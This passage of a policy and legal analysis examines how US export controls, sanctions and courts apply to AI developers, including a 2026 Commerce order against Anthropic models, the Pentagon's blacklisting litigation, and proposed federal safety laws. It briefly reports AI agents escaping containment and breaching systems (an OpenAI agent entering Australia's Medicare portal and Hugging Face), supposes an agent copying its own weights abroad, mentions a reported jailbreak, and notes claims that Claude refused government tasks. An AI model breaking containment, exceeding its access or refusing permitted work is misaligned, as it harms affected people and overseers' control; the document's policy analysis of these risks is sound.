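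The United States would lose information as well as sales if customers moved to open models. In September 2025 Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, Zhou reports. Anthropic could detect this because the model ran on servers it could monitor. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have had records to check.

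## What courts can check

No court has decided whether Commerce may use export law to switch off an American model. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June 2026 order, is a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management software for lawyers runs on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case.

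### Why export orders are hard to challenge

Most people who sue a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a court set aside a decision that breaks the law or is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. ECRA exempts export controls from most of the APA, including its provisions on court review, so a judge can't ask whether an Entity List decision or an is-informed letter was reasonable. OFAC's sanctions have no such exemption, so courts can review them under the APA.

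An exporter can still argue that BIS acted beyond its statute. In 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing. Because the company could not rely on the APA, it had to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and specific command, which is much harder than showing that BIS had misread the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, meaning a last attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

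A developer would struggle to meet that standard by arguing that a prompt is not an export, because the regulations leave room for doubt. A better claim against the June order would be that Commerce skipped the interagency and public notice steps, because section 4817 specifically requires them. A developer could also defy an order and contest the meaning of "export" at its criminal trial, but few boards would risk prosecution to do so.

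Courts can also hear constitutional claims, because they assume that Congress did not mean to bar such claims unless it said so very clearly. But a company may not know what evidence it has to answer. IEEPA lets the government show classified material to the judge alone, and in June officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the flaw in its model. Judges are also reluctant to overrule officials' predictions about threats to national security.

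Timing also matters, because a federal court can decide only a live dispute, and a case usually becomes moot when the government lifts the measure. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken his name off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. Legion could have made a similar argument, since Commerce remained free to send another letter. But it would have had to keep paying lawyers after it had regained use of the models.

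Anthropic had the most at stake but was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with Commerce and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A short-lived order can do most of its damage before a court hears the case, and the company best placed to sue may prefer to bargain. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", which is still an open question.

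### Xiaomi, Luokung and the right to an explanation

Companies have done better where the APA applies. On 14 January 2021, the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung on its list of Chinese military companies. A separate order under IEEPA barred Americans from buying listed companies' shares. Judge Rudolph Contreras in Washington suspended the restrictions on Xiaomi in March and on Luokung in May.

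The Pentagon based its case against Xiaomi mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award for entrepreneurs that its founder had won. Judge Contreras found that this was not substantial evidence of military ties, because ordinary consumer electronics use 5G and AI, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the award, including makers of infant formula. He also found that the Pentagon had not explained how its facts met the legal test. He doubted that the security interest was weighty, because the Pentagon had not used its power to list companies for almost twenty years.

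The main problem in Luokung's case was the word "affiliated". The statute covered companies affiliated with the Chinese military or a government ministry, and the Pentagon had read the word loosely enough to include firms with ordinary commercial ties to the state. Contreras held that affiliation meant effective control or common ownership, and that the Pentagon had no evidence of either.

Both rulings were preliminary, but the government removed the companies from the list instead of continuing to litigate. Congress had meanwhile written a broader definition for a new list. In 2025 another judge of the same court, Paul Friedman, upheld the listings of the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI under that definition.

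Zhipu could not use the Xiaomi ruling to challenge its own blacklisting because ECRA exempts such decisions from review under the APA. BIS gave one sentence of reasons and named no military customer, so a judge applying the APA might well have asked for more.

Due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing, has helped some companies when ordinary court review was unavailable. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Foreign investment law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The president could still have ordered the sale after a fair process. A foreign developer with no property or substantial presence in the United States probably could not make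 a due process claim.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In the closest test of blacklisting a US developer, the Pentagon (now calling itself the Department of War) used two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers from government technology contracts. It did not use Treasury or Commerce powers. Congress passed the older law in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks through foreign-made parts.

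According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

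On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

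Hegseth's post went far beyond military purchasing. Read literally, it would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and also distribute Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, because challenges under the newer of the two laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's contractor boycott and the designation under the older law. The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier.

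The other designation stayed in force. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and that its petition raised "novel and difficult questions". But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtained AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly. In June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

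The final rulings, a month apart, went in opposite directions.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Government-wide ban, contractor boycott, designation under the 2010 law | Designation under a 2018 law |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the statute allow it? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| First Amendment | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |
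| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's four-page risk memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. She thought officials' conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and the day after he signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

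The memo's main technical claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that a deployed model stays fixed and that the company cannot access it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin concluded that advance notice would have let Anthropic correct the mistake. She also held that the 2010 law did not authorise the boycott and that the designation was arbitrary.

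The D.C. Circuit focused on what Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and a recent dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed. The majority considered that enough under the 2018 law, which covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Lin had given the same incidents little weight. One involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

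The majority's First Amendment reasoning, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had still included it in a $200 million contract. Officials acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the speech question.

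The two findings on motive conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was reviewing wider measures that were not before the D.C. Circuit. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. It doesn't explain the wider measures, which also required the housing finance regulator to drop Claude and barred a contractor from using it for unrelated work.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law is harder to defend. The law's definition of a supply chain risk begins with sabotage and malicious functions, but Anthropic had disclosed its limits and negotiated over them openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Thayer (2026), however, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty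 a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to call the first one a security risk.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government had appealed against Lin's injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026) that the government was expected to fight the August judgment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

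### What carries over to export orders and sanctions

A developer could use Lin's First Amendment and due process reasoning against BIS or OFAC. Her finding that the designation was arbitrary rests on the APA, so the developer could not use it against BIS.

Her due process ruling depended on the government having both damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away a legal right. The D.C. Circuit accepted the same combination in August in Hesai's case, where the label "Chinese military company" also shut the firm out of some government contracts. Blocking an American developer would easily meet that test. The June letter is less certain to meet it, because it restricted two products and Commerce did not publicly call Anthropic an enemy.

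An export order should be easier to challenge in one respect. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to force an unwanted supplier on the military, but a court that suspended an export order would only let a company sell to willing customers. Lin drew a similar distinction between the government choosing its contractors and regulating everyone else.

Retaliation would be harder to prove. Commerce could say that it acted in June because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, just as the Pentagon pointed to a contract term. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon had blacklisted it three months earlier, but officials in another department made the June decision. A developer would probably need a document like the Pentagon's memo, and export officials who write short private letters may never produce one.

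### Whether code and weights are speech

A different First Amendment question would arise if the government required a licence to publish a model's weights. The leading case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. A California district court held in 1996 that source code was speech. The government then moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's rules, and Bernstein challenged those as well.

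A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in 1999 by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court. That made the rules a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The panel stressed that it did not consider all software expressive.

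The ruling never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could decide. Legion's case also ended without an answer because officials changed the measure. Other appeals courts later agreed that code can be speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did.

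Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. A person can read source code to learn how something works, while weights are billions of numbers that only a computer can use. Rozenshtein similarly argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights.

The strongest reply is that some people do study weights to learn how models work. A researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can examine its internal structure is doing something close to what Bernstein did. A company that posts a three-trillion-parameter model for businesses to run has a weaker claim. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment also generally protects AI output, partly because users have a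 right to receive information and to use tools to speak. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that stage, to accept that a chatbot's words were speech.

If a court gave model weights some protection as speech but treated them mainly as a working tool, the government would have to show that its rule served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement would have a good chance of meeting that standard if it covered only models that tests had shown could help a novice make a pathogen, and less chance if it covered every large model.

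How officials grant licences may matter as much as which models need them. Mark and Scher think a government approval system for model releases could survive a court challenge if it had enough procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The June letter set no published criteria or deadline, and ECRA bars ordinary court review. The *Bernstein* panel found similar faults in the encryption rules, so a court could strike down Commerce's procedure without deciding that people must be free to publish dangerous weights. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system would need new legislation, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency claims so much power over an industry.

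## How well the tools fit the aim of preventing catastrophe

A court can decide whether Commerce or the Treasury had the power to act against an AI developer, but a lawful order may still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. People who want to use these powers for that purpose rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises:

1. The power reaches whoever creates the risk.
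2. Officials use it because a model, or something people do with it, is dangerous.
3. It takes effect before the harm.
4. When the target complies, the risk falls and does not simply move elsewhere.
5. Officials lift the measure once the target has dealt with the risk, and do not trade it for something else.

The power does little good in any case where one of the first four is false. The fifth concerns incentives. An order that officials later bargain away may still keep a dangerous model from someone for a while, but companies will not spend money on safety to escape a measure that depends on trade talks.

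### Five cases

The premises are easier to judge against particular events:

- A foreign group uses an American model to break into computer networks, as a Chinese state-backed group tried to do with Anthropic's coding tool in 2025.
- A thief copies the weights of a frontier model.
- An AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's systems, or breaks into someone else's from there. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".
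- A foreign developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.
- A US citizen asks an American model for help with a biological weapon.

The ratings below are judgements about the powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Reaches the actor | Triggered by the danger | Acts before the harm | Lowers the risk | Lifted once fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign group's cyber attack | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
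| Theft of weights | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Misbehaving agent | No | No | No | No | Does not arise |
| Foreign open-weight release | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| US citizen and a bioweapon | No | No | No | No | Does not arise |

### Who the powers reach

Congress wrote most of these powers with foreign targets in mind, so they reach foreign hackers and developers easily. OFAC can block a hacking group and anyone who materially assists it. BIS can list a Chinese developer, and the chip rules apply to that developer even if it is not listed.

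When model weights are stolen, the developer has usually guarded them badly. Officials can sanction a foreign thief and its backers, as they did after the theft of Google's AI secrets. But no export or sanctions rule in force governs how an American developer guards weights in its own data centre in the United States. CFIUS can write security terms into a deal, but only when a foreign investor is buying a stake.

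In the Medicare breach, the victim was foreign and the company running the agent was American, but the powers are designed for the reverse case. IEEPA requires a threat from abroad. Commerce could have tried to bar foreigners from OpenAI's models, but a foreign customer had not caused the breach. Even if the agent had copied its own weights to a server in Sydney, no entry on BIS's control list would have required a licence for the transfer.

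On paper, Australian law fits the case better, because OpenAI is a foreign company there and Australia has its own sanctions for serious cyber incidents. It first used them in January 2024, against a Russian it blamed for stealing records from the health insurer Medibank. But few would expect Australia to freeze the assets of an ally's leading developer, so neither Australia nor the United States is likely to use sanctions against an American company whose agent escapes its control.

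Sanctions, export controls and investment rules do not apply at all to a US citizen who seeks a biological weapon with help from a US company's AI model. When an American asks an American company's model a question, nothing is exported and neither party is foreign. Developing such a weapon is a federal crime, but that law punishes the person who does it and does not require the AI developer to test its model first.

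### Could rules on foreign staff govern training?

Export law might reach further into a developer's operations through its employees, because many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States.

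If BIS told a developer that it needed a licence before any foreign employee could read the training code or copy the weights of its next model, the project would slow or stop while the company applied. BIS often attaches conditions to licences for foreign staff, and here it could require separate storage for the weights and a log of everyone who opened them. Those conditions would make theft harder and would apply before the developer released anything.

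A bolder official might add a condition that the developer test the model for danger before using it internally. That would be the closest current law comes to regulating training. It would also risk a lawsuit, because a condition on how US citizens use an American company's model has little to do with what a foreign engineer learns.

The developer could also avoid the licensing rule for foreign staff. The rule does not cover citizens or green card holders, and many researchers who came as students now hold green cards. The developer could finish a dangerous model with only these employees. A training run also needs no licence if no foreign person can inspect it. AI agents are not foreign persons either, so the rule will cover less of the research if agents take over more of it.

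### What sets the powers off

Officials have rarely used these powers because a model was dangerous. BIS cut off ZTE for lying to investigators and listed Zhipu for military ties. The remote-access rule depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, and the complaint against Moonshot was that it had copied an American product. A Chinese developer could not improve its position under any of these measures by making its next model much safer.

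The June 2026 order came closer to the aim of preventing catastrophe, because officials acted on a reported way to bypass a model's safeguards. But its ban depended on nationality, so it did not cover American criminals, who posed the same danger if they had the same prompts.

Sanctions for trade-secret theft depend partly on the danger the theft poses, but a threat to the economy is enough. Stealing an advertising system could therefore lead to sanctions, as could stealing a model that can design a pathogen.

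BIS could tie its export controls more closely to the danger without a new statute. Its rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China already requires an American laboratory to test the speed of the chips in each shipment, so there is precedent for outside testing as a condition of a licence. BIS could also ask the buyer for evidence that models trained on those chips had passed tests for biological and cyber danger. Chinese developers would be unlikely to let American testers in, but might accept a laboratory in a third country in return for a reliable supply of chips.

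### Timing, and where the risk goes

Sanctions usually come after the harm. Those over the theft of Google's AI secrets came years later, and although they may discourage future thefts, they do not retrieve the stolen files.

Chip controls take effect much earlier, before a developer has trained anything. This timing is their main attraction for someone worried about catastrophe, but it also makes them very imprecise, because officials cannot know which of the models they delay would have been dangerous. The controls also help somewhat after a model is stolen. Running a single copy of a model as large as Moonshot's K3 takes about ten H200 chips, so a thief who wants to run thousands of copies has to obtain tens of thousands of chips.

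Officials can issue an order like the one in June after a model's release and before its first serious misuse, but only if someone tells them about the problem, as Amazon did then. Australian officials did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months, so even a power to act very quickly would not have let them respond in time.

Attackers who lose access to an American model can switch to an open one, such as the DeepSeek model used in the South Korean bank break-ins. Cutting off access to a hosted model therefore lowers the risk only to the extent that the model is more capable than the best open one.

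Export orders could also shift the risk to models that developers keep in-house. A developer risks an order when it releases a model to customers, but not when it keeps the model for its own use. A company that fears another order like the one in June might therefore keep its strongest model in-house for longer, running large numbers of agents on research. Foreign hackers would then have no access to the model, but more of the danger would come from agents like the one that reached Medicare, and these powers are weakest against that danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain agents in the weeks before late August 2026.

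### Relief for the wrong reasons

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The payments did not reduce any danger that would have justified blocking the sales.

During the trade truce, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held back listings and the affiliates rule. Officials may have had good reasons, but none concerned anything a listed company had done to become safer.

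Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the Trump administration prefers to govern through discretion and dealmaking, and that large AI companies may prefer this too because they expect to influence the deals. A small developer with no access to the White House would do worse under this system. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that some developers had made large donations to Trump or Trump-related projects while lobbying for exemptions. Although this does not prove that a donation ever bought relief, it means that a company in trouble could try donating or lobbying instead of fixing its model.

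The June order is the best counterexample, since Commerce lifted it soon after Anthropic trained a classifier to guard against the reported flaw. But Anthropic also made other concessions, and nobody outside the talks knows how much the classifier influenced the decision.

### The powers that exist today

Despite these faults, Commerce got two frontier models taken offline within hours in June. Defenders of the export powers add that no American safety statute can stop a release. That claim needs checking because legislators were active in 2026.

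California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

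None of these laws lets an official stop a model. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. New York's legislature tried to go further and first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how the governor's amendments then brought the act closer to California's. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law.

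Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance an AI Emergency Button Act, and the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a power to block releases and would also override state AI laws.

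The defenders are right about the law as of early December. Mark and Scher suggest that emergency powers might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but these are mostly the same powers directed at foreign actors.

The argument is weaker on what the export powers can stop. They cover hosted models, which the developer could switch off anyway, but not published weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo.

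Speed also helps only if officials can tell which models to stop. In June they acted before the government's new testing process existed. The Brennan Center points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff. If the government can halt any model in an evening but has few people who can assess models, it will probably halt some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones.

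### Do chip controls buy time or feed a race?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that keeping advanced chips from China gives democracies a lead, and that they can use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. Anthropic also benefits when Chinese rivals fall behind, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued the opposite in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025). They think the controls have deepened mistrust without stopping Chinese progress, and that the two countries should cooperate on the dangers they share. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a middle position in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states, but warn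 that an American attempt to dominate the world through AI would invite sabotage.

A simple model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has room for both sides. Two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Care slows a team down by the same amount. If both teams know how far apart they are, the leader's level of care, up to a maximum of 1, is:

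care = lead ÷ enmity

Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team is as happy for its rival to win safely as it would be to win. At 1, it considers a safe win by its rival as bad as a disaster. If the leader took more care than the formula allows, the team behind would do better by cutting corners to overtake it.

In the model, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a level of care of 0.6. If chip controls raise only the lead, to 0.4, care rises to 0.8. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, care falls to 0.5, and the world is worse off than it was without the controls, despite the bigger lead. Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, so the model cannot settle the dispute. But it does show that Amodei and the critics can both be right about the part of the problem they describe.

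The model also includes only two teams, but American developers compete with one another as well as with China. A company that is a year ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of an American rival, so it cannot safely slow down alone. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chip controls can create time for that, but no American law requires developers to use the time for safety.

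The evidence on whether chip controls hinder cooperation with China is mixed. The controls have not made agreement impossible. In November 2024, two years after the first broad chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But Beijing sometimes suspends safety talks to punish Washington, as it did in July 2024, when it halted talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

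An incident channel is especially easy to undermine because it depends on each side admitting failures. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped during a test on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, American companies would learn about a dangerous behaviour from a full report. But BIS would also learn where a Chinese company had found its computing power, which might lead to a new restriction. A cautious official in Beijing would leave out the location or not report the incident at all. The United States could reduce that fear by promising not to use incident reports to enforce chip rules, much as some aviation authorities protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

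### What laws written for the purpose would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of safety evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models whether or not a foreign customer is involved.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This requirement would address the case of a US citizen seeking a weapon, because the regulator could refuse or delay approval of a model that would help anyone get one. A licensing law could also cover an American developer's open weights, subject to the First Amendment.

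Licensing that applies only at release would still not cover an agent used inside a developer's laboratory. The draft SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would address this more directly by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a stated level of human oversight. It is the only one of the three that could make a developer use its lead to take more care.

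Such laws are slow, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once. Mark and Scher think ordinary rulemaking may prove too cumbersome for a technology that changes this quickly. Export controls are faster because Congress exempted them from most rulemaking procedures, but those procedures also let a company learn the government's reasons and respond to them. The Center for American Progress proposes as a compromise a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the order.

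Officials often do not know what incidents have happened. Incident reporting would fill that gap, which neither licensing nor export law covers well. California's duty to report a loss of control applies only when it causes death or injury, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare breach unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. A federal bill from July, the FRONTIER Act, would count theft of weights and loss of control as incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reports backed by a power to investigate, and more visibility into how developers use models internally.

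Reporting requirements do not keep an AI agent contained, though. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Another bill would make it easier for developers to warn one another about cyber attacks and stolen capabilities. It would let them share information about threats, with safeguards against collusion, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). For example, Anthropic could tell OpenAI about a group it had banned so that OpenAI could watch for it.

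Mandatory outside testing would address the problem officials faced in June, when they and Anthropic disagreed about whether a flaw was serious and had no agreed way to find out. The main dispute is over who should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose among competing private verifiers. The objection is reasonable, because a verifier that fails too many models may lose customers.

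Developers have already agreed to a version of this without a law. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits by law, from January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

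Testing also has a practical limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist. An inspector cannot certify that a model is unable to help with a pathogen without an agreed way to measure that. A statute could fund the research, but a pass mark set before the methods were ready would provide less assurance than it appeared to.

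All of these laws would still have trouble with a Chinese developer that trains a model in China and posts its weights online. Congress can forbid American companies to host the model, but it cannot make the developer test it before release or keep people from downloading it elsewhere. Export controls can delay the training, which domestic safety law cannot do. The alternative is an agreement in which Chinese regulators apply similar tests, and access to American chips is one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange.
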